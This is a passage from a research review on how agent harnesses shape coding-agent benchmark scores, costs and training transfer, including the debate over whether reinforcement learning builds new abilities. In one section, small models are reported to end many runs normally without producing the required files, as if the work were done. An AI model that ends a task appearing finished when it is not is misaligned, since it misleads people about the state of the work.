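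Some pairings of model and harness did produce clear differences. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because some of its replies hit a length limit. When that happens, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard problems, but the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

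If training tied a model's ability closely to its developer's harness, the model should do noticeably worse in other harnesses. Two other studies tested this with leading models. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) ran 80 private tasks in the developers' harnesses and in a neutral one, deepagents. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark on software for running AI models, used 53 tasks with three attempts each and mini-SWE-agent as the neutral harness.

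| Study | Model | Tasks | Developer's harness | Neutral harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjmandi | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Arjmandi | GPT-5.5 | 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% |
| *SWE-Serve* | Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 69.8% | 75.5% |
| *SWE-Serve* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 73.6% | 75.5% |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 | 95.1% | 93.1% (mini-SWE-agent), 93.4% (OpenCode) |

None of these models depends heavily on its developer's harness, but smaller effects remain possible. Arjmandi's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.8 runs from 10 points in favour of the neutral harness to 7.5 points in favour of Anthropic's. The two developers' agents had disagreed in an earlier round on nearly a third of the 80 tasks, compared with 9% of the full collection, so the averages don't represent ordinary work.

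An average can also hide opposite effects on different kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in the neutral one on repository tasks, but almost 24 points higher on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and there were only 19 contest problems. Time limits also affect scores. In the neutral harness, 32 of 160 attempts with this model hit the 20-minute limit, compared with one in Anthropic's. Eleven of the 32 had already produced a correct patch, and Arjmandi counted them as successes. If they had counted as failures, the neutral harness would have scored about 43%, almost 6 points below Anthropic's, though that gap is still within the study's margin of error.

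METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found much the same with longer tasks. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's simple loop. GPT-5 did slightly worse in Codex than in METR's harness, but the difference wasn't significant. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished by offering further help, though there was no user. This suggests that product harnesses gain little in such tests partly because people normally use them interactively.

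Equal scores in two harnesses don't show why the model works in both. Its training may have taught it general skills, its developer may have trained it in many harnesses, or the two harnesses may have similar tools. Small models can be much less flexible. For example, Qwen3.5-4B failed almost completely in Codex before training.

### Larger differences in cost

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models on 50 terminal tasks in three harnesses. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness.

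Much of that gap may come from how tokens were counted. Vats and Golev used the total that Goose reported, but for OpenCode they added up the prompt, the reply and cached text. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, their figures imply about 750 tokens per turn in Goose and about 26,000 in OpenCode. A harness that resends its instructions and the history at every turn could hardly use only 750, so Goose's total probably leaves out most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev mention token accounting as a possible cause, but they treat the gap as a real difference in cost.

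Arjmandi made an accounting error of this kind and later corrected it. Some software includes cached text in its input token count and some does not, and Arjmandi's program counted cached text twice for the neutral harness. After the correction, each solved task cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in the neutral harness with Claude Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The Claude figure remains uncertain because 58 runs ended without a record of usage.

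Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's own tokens and the model's list price. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. One cause is the text that the harness sends before the conversation at every step, which is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But less text per step doesn't always make a run cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, where it took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

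Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* reports the largest comparison, with 22 harness configurations, five models, 62 terminal tasks and four attempts at each, or 27,280 runs. Depending on the model, the most expensive harness cost 1.8 to 5.0 times as much per task, on average, as the cheapest. Codex was the cheapest harness with GLM-5.3 but only the 16th cheapest with Kimi-K3. The harnesses' average pass rates ranged from 50.6% to 61.9%. That range is wider than in most of the comparisons above, partly because comparing 22 harnesses instead of three widens the gap between the best and the worst. Runta has a commercial interest in such tests because it sells the computing environment in which the trials ran, but its result is consistent with Liu and Han's finding that the best harness depends on the model.

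### Where the harness decides the result

Very small models can fail in a harness that works well for large ones. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five harnesses, on 18 tasks that each required the agent to produce files. The agent produced none of the required files in 127 of 357 usable runs, and 85 of these runs ended normally, as if the work were done. In mini-SWE-agent, the harness in which Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, 69% of runs produced none of the files. The share was 6% in Mingbird, which Wang and Huang built for small models.

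Mingbird's main feature is a set of checks that must pass before a run can end. Turning them off made no clear difference to the scores. A simple rule that blocks repeated tool calls helped the smallest model much more. Without that rule, its average score fell by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result comes from few tasks, and Wang and Huang also designed the task suite. But the mechanism is plausible, since weak models often get stuck in loops.

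A short context window has a similar effect. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of one harness. One kept the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled up and intervened when the work stalled or repeated itself. The second version raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 72 out of 169. Current models usually have much larger context windows.

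A poor connection to the benchmark can also lower a harness's score. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses with three models over 22,050 runs, and one harness, Hermes Agent, had the highest average with all three. This seems to conflict with Liu and Han's finding that no harness leads consistently. However, Liu and Han point out that one harness in this benchmark scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one, so some of the differences may reflect the connections rather than the harnesses.

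None of these cases involves a leading model, but *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that the harness can have a large effect on one. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that take several steps to answer. Starace ran five models in three harnesses, which differed in how they split planning from action, and the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder questions they depended on it more.

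Hu and colleagues also found that on more open-ended work, strong models can gain the most from a harness with more features. In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a program from scratch by studying how a working copy behaves. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. Weaker models got no consistent benefit from OpenCode. When features were added to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, file tools raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.6 points, and subagents designed for this kind of task raised it by 5.9. Context compaction lowered it by 4.9, probably because the summaries left out details the agent needed later. A harness has more to organise in a rebuild than in a repair, which usually changes only a few functions, because the new program has to match the original in thousands of small ways.

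The answer also depends on which harnesses are compared. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a leaderboard covering 18 models and found that harnesses explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. Most of the harnesses in their data were built for one particular benchmark, and the study compared these with a general harness in which the model acts by writing Python code. These designs differ from each other more than Claude Code and OpenCode do, so a larger effect is unsurprising.

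### Improving a harness without training

If the harness limits what a model can do, developers can improve the harness without changing the weights. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, automated this with GPT-5.4. They started from a harness with only a shell. In each round, one agent attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, another read the trajectories and wrote up the causes of failure, and a third changed the harness's tools, memory or instructions. The third agent also predicted which tasks each change would fix, and the system undid changes that didn't work. After ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the score had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex.

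The gain is six or seven tasks, and Lin and colleagues measured it on the same tasks they had used to improve the harness. They also reported the best version from the ten rounds, which probably overstates the gain a little. The finished harness raised three other models' scores by 5 to 10 points on those tasks, so the changes weren't specific to GPT-5.4, though they may have been specific to the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which wasn't used to improve the harness, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two problems, though the agent used 12% fewer tokens. *Claw-SWE-Bench* also reports gains from an automatically improved harness, measured on the same tasks used to improve it.

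The largest recent effect in a leading model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. Karten, Zhang and Thomas of the company Prime Intellect report in *Prime Agent* that Claude Opus 5 scored 95.5% in their harness, above the reported baseline for human experts. The model's only tool is a Python session that stays open throughout the run, so the model can store its history in variables and start subagents from its own code. Measuring how much this design contributed to the score would also require the same model's score in the standard setup.

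OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's figures, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A different setup was enough to raise the score, but someone who had seen only the 70.3% might have concluded that the model needed more training on such environments.

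## Training in one harness and testing in another

To find out what a model learns by training inside a harness, researchers have to train it in one harness and test it in another. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the models in commercial coding agents.

### Knowing the task and knowing the interface

An agent may fail because it doesn't know what to do, or because it knows but can't get its tools to do it. In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) distinguish task competence, the knowledge and reasoning needed to solve a task, from interface competence, the ability to act on that knowledge through a given harness. A model that picks the right treatment from a patient's record but submits it in a format the harness rejects lacks only interface competence.

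Lee and colleagues tested the distinction on four benchmarks, none of them about software repair. MedAgentBench uses a simulated medical records system, AppWorld uses a set of simulated apps, and Reasoning Gym uses program-generated puzzles. BFCL tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments, sometimes over several turns. For each benchmark, they trained Qwen3-4B in up to three harnesses and held out a fourth for testing. Some of these harnesses are complete programs, such as mini-SWE-agent and Goose. Others differ mainly in whether the model has to write its actions as native tool calls, JSON, XML or Python.

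The harness mattered a great deal even before training. Qwen3-4B solved about 4% of MedAgentBench in Terminus-2, a terminal-based harness, 36% in the benchmark's own harness and 50% in the XML one. Models also solved some tasks in weaker harnesses that they failed in the best one. For the larger Qwen3-32B, such tasks made up 17% of all solved tasks on MedAgentBench, 11% on multi-turn BFCL and 5% on Reasoning Gym. Chance must explain part of this, because the comparison uses only one attempt per task.

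### Practising with the answer supplied

An ordinary training example combines solving a task with operating a harness. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues invented harness rehearsal, in which a program adds the operations that lead to a correct result to each training task's instruction. The environment and the verifier stay the same. One rehearsal instruction is to list the files in a folder, take the first name that doesn't start with a dot, and create a new file with that name in its title. The model doesn't have to work out a solution, but it still has to write each call correctly, read the result and use it in the next call.

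Lee and colleagues then tested four versions of Qwen3-4B in a target harness. The first had no extra training. They trained the second on successful task examples from other harnesses, which teach the task but not the target interface. The third had only rehearsal in the target harness, and the fourth had both kinds of training. The table also includes a comparison with training on ordinary task examples from the target harness.

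| Benchmark and target harness | Untrained | Task examples from other harnesses | Rehearsal | Both | Task examples from target harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL multi-turn, native tool calls | 44.6% | 8.5% | 32.5% | 58.8% | 55.2% |
| MedAgentBench, Terminus-2 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 34.4% | 21.7% |
| Reasoning Gym, Terminus-2 | 18.0% | 19.8% | 20.0% | 37.0% | 54.7% |

On BFCL, the full training raised the score by 14 points, from the untrained model's 44.6%. The gain is 50 points only when measured from 8.5%. Each half of the training lowered the score on its own, and if the two effects had simply added up, the score would have fallen below zero.

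The model had learned a lot from the examples from other harnesses. Its score rose from 33.5% to 47.4% in the JSON harness and from 28.2% to 52.5% in the Python one. But it couldn't apply what it had learned when it had to use native tool calls, because training on the other two formats had damaged its ability to write them. Rehearsal repaired that ability, so the model could use its knowledge of the tasks and its score rose.

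On MedAgentBench the combination even beat ordinary examples from the target harness. When Lee and colleagues took a model trained in all three harnesses and replaced its Terminus-2 task examples with an equal number of rehearsals, its Terminus-2 score rose from 16.9% to 34.4%, so more data can't explain the benefit of rehearsal there.

The two competences are harder to separate on Reasoning Gym, where rehearsal meant copying out a supplied answer and so taught nothing about the puzzles. The combination slightly more than doubled the untrained score but stayed almost 18 points below ordinary training in the target harness. Some of what a model needs may belong to neither competence alone, such as knowing when to write a short script in the terminal instead of reasoning in its head. The model that demonstrated the rehearsals had already trained on tasks in the target harness, so the experiment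 doesn't show how well rehearsal would work in a harness that no model has yet learned.

### Distillation damages other interfaces, reinforcement learning mostly doesn't

Distillation in one harness can ruin performance in another. After Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on BFCL examples with native tool calls, its score with native calls rose from 44.6% to 53.8%, but its score in the JSON harness fell from 33.5% to 0.1%. Its score in the XML harness, which they never used for training, fell from 20.6% to 2.5%. Rehearsal with native calls did the same damage, reducing the JSON score to zero, although it taught the model almost nothing about the tasks. The model had apparently learned to write one kind of call regardless of the format the harness required.

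The harm depends on which harnesses are paired, though. On AppWorld, examples from mini-SWE-agent raised the score in a Python-based harness from 4.2% to 14.2%, slightly more than the Python-based harness's own examples did. Both harnesses let the model act by writing code, so habits from one may have helped in the other.

Training on examples from all three harnesses prevented most of the damage. On multi-turn BFCL, the model trained this way scored 60.2% with native calls, 50.2% in JSON and 49.1% in Python, better in each than the model trained on that format alone. It also had more training examples than the single-format models, so its advantage may not be due entirely to variety. In harnesses it had never seen, its score rose from 50.1% to 71.8% on MedAgentBench but fell from 17.6% to 9.8% on the hard puzzles of Reasoning Gym.

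Reinforcement learning in a single harness was much safer. Lee and colleagues applied GRPO to the untrained model in MedAgentBench's own harness only, then tested the model in the other three. They did the same on Reasoning Gym, training in Terminus-2.

| Benchmark | Harness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Own harness (training) | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| | Terminus-2 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
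| | Native tool calls | 24.3% | 25.1% |
| | XML | 50.1% | 57.2% |
| Reasoning Gym, easy | Terminus-2 (training) | 18.8% | 41.1% |
| | mini-SWE-agent | 58.7% | 59.9% |
| | Goose | 24.6% | 28.7% |
| | Aider | 20.8% | 22.0% |

The model improved by 22 to 24 points in the harness it was trained in but by only 2 to 3 points on average in the others, though its performance didn't collapse in any of them. More of the gain carried over when the model could already operate the other harnesses. After the three-harness distillation, GRPO in Terminus-2 alone added 26 points in that harness and 10.5 points with native tool calls, which the GRPO training never used.

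A likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning adjusts behaviour the model already produces, whereas distillation trains it towards another model's text. But Lee and colleagues also calculated the distillation loss over the whole trajectory, including the harness's messages, while applying GRPO only to the tokens the model wrote. Some of the damage from distillation could therefore come from learning to predict one harness's messages, which many developers leave out of the loss.

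### Two studies that seem to disagree

If training in one harness transfers poorly to others, training in many might transfer better. Two studies from autumn 2026 tried this with reinforcement learning and got very different results.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on software repair using attempts from four harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They wanted to know how GRPO should group these attempts. If every attempt at a task succeeds in OpenHands and fails in Aider, for example, comparing attempts only within each harness gives them all an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from them. Pooling the attempts rewards what the model did in OpenHands and discourages what it did in Aider. This might teach the model to repair bugs, or only teach it habits that suit OpenHands.

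Pooling attempts across harnesses gave every attempt a nonzero advantage, whereas grouping them by harness left 55% with an advantage of zero. Pooling made hardly any difference to the scores, however. Reinforcement learning raised the average SWE-bench Verified score in the four training harnesses by 0.48 points with separate groups and 0.77 points with pooling. The larger gain is about four problems in 500, and its confidence interval includes zero. In a minimal harness held out from training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. The choice of harness affected scores far more, with averages ranging from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands.

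Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) created their own range of harnesses in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They divided a harness into five components: the system prompt, the tools, how results appear, context handling and the order of work. They made three versions of each, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. One version of the tools, for instance, replaces the usual names with meaningless labels and adds decoy tools that do nothing.

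Training on all 243 harnesses would have spread a fixed budget thinly, so the researchers chose a subset in which every pair of versions from two different components appears equally often. Two components with three versions each can combine in nine ways, so the subset's size must be a multiple of nine. A bound from the theory of experimental design requires at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 harnesses, so the smallest possible subset has 18. The model practised each task in two similar harnesses from this set.

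They compared the result with reinforcement learning in one fixed harness, testing each in 18 other configurations from the 243 and in Anthropic's Claude Code. The table shows the published GRPO scores averaged over three benchmarks of work with files, such as research, scheduling and professional documents.

| Model | Training | 18 unseen configurations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 19.3% | 24.5% |
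| | One harness | 31.1% | 28.6% |
| | 18 harnesses | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| | One harness | 39.1% | 35.4% |
| | 18 harnesses | 44.4% | 41.2% |

With the smaller model, training in 18 harnesses beat training in one by 9.8 points on the unseen configurations and by almost 9 in Claude Code. The advantage was smaller for the 30-billion-parameter model. With PPO instead of GRPO, it was 3.6 points for the smaller model and 4.9 for the larger one. The Claude Code result is more convincing because the 18 unseen configurations only recombine components the model had already encountered, which makes them a fairly mild test of novelty.

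Training in 18 harnesses instead of one barely lowered scores in the original harness. On ClawGym-Bench, the benchmark closest to the training tasks, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% after single-harness training and 59.6% after training in 18. In the unseen configurations, the single-harness version fell to 48.1%, while the 18-harness version scored 58.6%.

More variety didn't always help. Training on three well-chosen harnesses produced most of the small model's improvement on ClawGym-Bench, and training on all 243 did worse than training on a balanced set of 18, even though the 243 included the test configurations. The model scored about five points lower on that benchmark when the 18 were chosen at random.

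### What could explain the difference

The headline gains are measured against different baselines. Le and colleagues compared the model after multi-harness reinforcement learning with the model just before it, and they had no single-harness version. Bai and colleagues compared multi-harness with single-harness training. Compared with the model before training, Bai and colleagues' small model gained more than 21 points on the unseen configurations, so the gap between the studies is wider than the headline gains of 9.8 and 0.77 points suggest.

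| | Le and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B |
| Work | Software repair | General work with files |
| Training tasks | 183 | Drawn from 13,500 |
| Rollouts | 5,543, recorded in advance | 38,400 with GRPO, made during training |
| Score before reinforcement learning | About 6% | 19% and 31% |

Le and colleagues replayed a fixed set of recorded attempts. This made their comparison of grouping rules clean, because both versions learned from the same data, but the model could not try new behavior and learn from the results. Bai and colleagues generated new rollouts throughout 300 steps of training, so each round could correct the mistakes of the last. This difference probably matters, though there is some evidence against it. Le and colleagues also ran a version that collected new attempts halfway through, and it scored only 0.13 points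 higher in the held-out harness, with an interval from −0.85 to +1.10. However, that version refreshed its data only once, which is far less often than in Bai and colleagues' training.

Qwen3-8B's low starting score may matter just as much. It solved about one repair in seventeen, so it usually failed whatever the harness. Better tool use helps little if the model can't find the fix. Bai and colleagues' models had more successes to learn from on workspace tasks, and they practiced on a much wider range of tasks, 13,500 rather than 183.

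Training in Le and colleagues' experiment also barely changed what the model did. They sorted its steps into types such as searching, editing and testing, then measured how much the mix changed. Moving the same model to another harness changed the mix at least 59 times as much as reinforcement learning did. The study is good evidence that pooling rewards doesn't make weak training effective, but much weaker evidence against multi-harness training in general. Le and colleagues say their findings may not apply to agents with higher solve rates.

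Bai and colleagues' results also show that the collapses in Lee and colleagues' experiments do not always occur. They fine-tuned the small model on examples from the assistant OpenClaw and tested it in Claude Code, where it scored 35.1%, more than ten points above the untrained model. A version trained with reinforcement learning through OpenClaw scored 33.4%. Distillation in one harness therefore transferred well in this case, and slightly better than reinforcement learning. Single-harness distillation seems risky but not always harmful, and the risk is probably greatest when two harnesses require different formats for the same action.

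### Adding a better harness after training

A developer might hope to train a model in a simple harness and improve the harness later. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested whether this works in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. They built three harnesses. The sparse one gives each tool a one-line description. The middle one also lists the tools that would work at each step. The rich one adds detailed tool descriptions and a reminder of what the agent is carrying.

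Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, three times in each setting. The richer harness generally gave higher scores, and with GRPO the smaller model in the rich harness beat the larger one in the sparse harness by 14 points. But the gain depended on training in the richer harness. The 7-billion-parameter model trained in the sparse harness and tested in the rich one scored 22.5 points lower than the version trained in the rich harness. With the middle harness, the gap was 20.7 points.

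A little more training in the rich harness closed part of the gap. The 3-billion-parameter model, trained in the sparse harness with a variant of GRPO that gives separate credit to each step, scored 67.6% when tested in the rich one. Training it there for another 20% of the original training budget raised this to 75.9%, compared with 82.1% when it was trained there from the start.

Changing the tools did more harm to performance. In one test, Kim and colleagues merged the 13 tools into five, so that a call named "Go" became a "ReceptacleControl" call with "navigate_to" as one of its arguments. The actions in the simulated house stayed the same. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO in the sparse harness solved 2.7% of tasks with the new tools, compared with 13.5% for the untrained model. Here reinforcement learning clearly damaged performance with another interface, an effect that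 Lee and colleagues didn't see.

Invalid tool calls were the problem in another version of the same model, trained with the GRPO variant. When this version was trained in the sparse harness, 81% of its calls with the new tools were invalid. It often invented names such as "GoToLocation", which belonged to neither the old set nor the new one. When it was trained in the rich harness, almost 96% of its calls had a valid format, and its success rate fell only from 86.9% to 69.6%. A model that practises with the same 13 short calls can succeed without using their descriptions, so it may learn to ignore them. Longer descriptions could have prevented this, much as Bai and colleagues' meaningless tool names force a model to rely on the description of what each tool does.

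The richer harnesses also gave the agent facts about the simulator, including which tools would work next, so part of their benefit comes from this extra information. The advice to build the harness first may apply mainly to small models. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with no training in ALFWorld, solved 17% of the hardest tasks in the sparse harness and 61% in the rich one. The larger models also benefited immediately when Lin and colleagues gave them an automatically improved harness.

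### Adapters as a way around interference

Hugging Face trains a separate adapter for each harness instead of training one model for all of them. If an adapter makes the model worse in other harnesses, the developer can leave it out when using them, so the kind of damage Lee and colleagues measured can't spread. A merged adapter, like the one 林 describes, is more convenient but lacks that protection.

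*Harness Adapters for All, Now!* (Burtenshaw and Younes B, 2026) describes a second round of this work, with adapters for six harnesses and a different model, Inkling 2 Mini. It attributes the benefit largely to familiarity with a harness's tools. Harness rehearsal would test this well, because it leaves out learning to solve the tasks. If an adapter trained only on rehearsals produced most of the 16-point gain in Pi, the gain would come mainly from familiarity with the interface.

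### How much of the gain is familiarity

When a small model starts badly in a harness, most of its gain from training probably comes from becoming familiar with that harness. Training with GRPO on MedAgentBench added 24 points in the training harness and fewer than 3 on average in other harnesses. Polar's experiment also fits this explanation, since the same 4-billion-parameter model gained 22.6 points in Codex, an unfamiliar harness, and 0.6 in Qwen's own harness.

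However, poor transfer can make this share look larger than it is. The BFCL model that scored 8.5% with native tool calls had learned a good deal about the tasks, but its score didn't reflect that. Testing in an unfamiliar harness therefore measures only the minimum a model has learned about the tasks. To measure the rest, researchers have to teach the model the new interface separately, as Lee and colleagues did.

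Gains from training in varied harnesses carry over better. Bai and colleagues' small model gained about 21.5 points on the unseen configurations and almost 13 in Claude Code, and the larger one gained 13.6 and 9. Around 60% to 70% of the improvement therefore carried over to a commercial harness that the models had never used. Even the improvement that carried over may include general interface skills, such as reading tool descriptions carefully and recovering from errors. The largest improvements were in keeping track of progress, following the required procedure and recovering from failures, which are useful in almost any harness but have little to do with the content of a task.

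It is unclear how far this applies to leading models, because the largest model in the controlled comparisons had 30 billion parameters and used about 3 billion at a time. Studies that tested models in different harnesses without retraining them don't settle the question, because their results conflict. *HarnessTax* (2026), from UC Berkeley and the evaluation company Arena, found that success rates barely differed between harnesses. *How good is your harness?* found that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing the best harness helped about as much as choosing the best model.

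If a large model works equally well in every harness, its training may be the reason. Le and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open model, varied the harness configuration during reinforcement learning. If other leading developers do the same, their models are flexible partly because they were trained in many harnesses, and a model of the same size trained in only one might be much less flexible.

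## New abilities or better use of existing ones

A model's score can rise because the model has become familiar with a harness's tools, or because training has made it succeed often on tasks it used to solve only rarely. The second test is stricter and requires success on tasks where the starting model fails however many times it tries.

### How pass@k works

Researchers look for such tasks by giving the model many attempts and reporting pass@k. They usually run more attempts than they need, say *n*, count the successes, *c*, and calculate

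$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* attempts that contain no success. If a model solves a task in 2 of 16 attempts, there are 12,870 ways to pick 8 of the 16, and 3,003 of them contain neither success. Pass@8 is therefore 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 77%. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

An invented example shows how pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Before training, a model has a 10% chance per attempt on 80 of 100 tasks and a 1% chance on the other 20. After training, it has a 50% chance on 70 tasks and no chance on the other 30.

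| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 35.0% |
| 8 | 47.1% | 69.7% |
| 16 | 68.1% | 70.0% |
| 64 | 89.4% | 70.0% |
| 256 | 98.5% | 70.0% |

The trained model is four times as likely as the untrained one to succeed in a single attempt, but the untrained model overtakes it at 18 attempts because it has at least a small chance of solving every task. The trained model is the better choice for someone who uses only the first answer, even though it can solve fewer of the tasks.

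### The case against new abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models, comparing them before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

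A model with hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem will sometimes guess the correct answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. They found at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 problems. The curves looked the same in programming, where guessing a passing program is close to impossible.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on solutions the starting model could already produce. Two other findings support this. On a set of competition problems, the starting model also solved almost every problem that the trained model solved. The starting model also gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own most typical ones, though this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its starting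 model at every number of attempts tested.

There is also evidence from work with no training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites an experiment in which Karan and Du matched the performance of trained models by resampling the untrained model's own answers, guided by the probability the model assigned to them. Smaller reports need more caution. *What Broke & Why* calls its result "decisive" after pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, but those figures would be consistent with solving 20 and then 19 of 30 problems, so the drop may be a single problem.

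Yue and colleagues didn't test agents, but they suggest that interacting with an environment over many turns might give a model new experience that single replies don't.

### Replies from mathematics and toy problems

Some of the published crossings may not be real. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, notes that the scores for different values of *k* come from the same attempts, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. With an interval for the whole curve, only one of nine public models showed a crossing, and only narrowly. After a correction for testing several models, none did.

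Length limits can also create or hide a crossing. An attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure, and untrained models run out more often. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model ran out in 30.6% of attempts, while its trained version, DeepScaleR, ran out in 12.2%. On the same 1,000 problems, their curves didn't cross at that limit, crossed within the margin of error at 16,000, and clearly crossed at 32,000.

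Some researchers argue that the models in these comparisons hadn't trained for long enough. Yang tested ProRL, a model of the same size from work that makes this argument, on 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit. It still fell behind its starting model at some point between 12 and 63 attempts. Two trained models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss in up to 128 attempts. Longer training therefore doesn't seem to be enough for a small model, though larger ones may not have the problem.

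Yang's data also show that training does more than sharpen. The untrained model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On average, hard problems became easier. The loss at large *k* came from the 2% to 3% of solvable problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

**Harder tasks.** *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a falling pass@256 is weak evidence that a model has learned nothing new. If a model has already solved a problem once, further practice on it adds almost nothing to pass@256, but it can reduce the variety of the model's answers. In the experiments, the model did begin to solve new problems, mostly early in training, while losses accumulated later. When the updates came only from problems with no success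 in eight attempts, pass@256 rose. (Ordinary GRPO gets no signal from such a group, so the gain presumably came from penalising wrong answers or from later attempts that succeeded.)

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that came before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but it only sharpened the model when supervised fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions came first. Agent developers usually train on examples first, so some of the ability that reinforcement learning appears to sharpen may have come from those examples.

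**Combining existing skills.** A model might be able to perform each step of a solution but not combine the steps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using made-up transformations of text strings. They found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine transformations it can already perform. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect in mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 46.4% on three-part problems after ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.7% when its training included two-part problems.

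Other experiments found limits. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, teaching each skill separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed when a problem needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five sub-problems helped a great deal if the model had first seen examples of two-part chains, but not at all if it had seen only the separate skills. The results are mostly consistent with the idea that models need to practise combining skills, and that this practice works only if they sometimes succeed.

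The best evidence for new combinations of existing skills comes from a setting where researchers know everything the model saw in pretraining. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* trained a small model on rules for rewriting symbols and then rewarded only correct final answers. The model learned to solve problems that its pretrained version rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Because the pretrained version did occasionally succeed, the ability may not be entirely new. The result is still relevant to agents, whose work consists largely of combining skills in this way, because the output of one tool call determines the next.

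### What happens with tools

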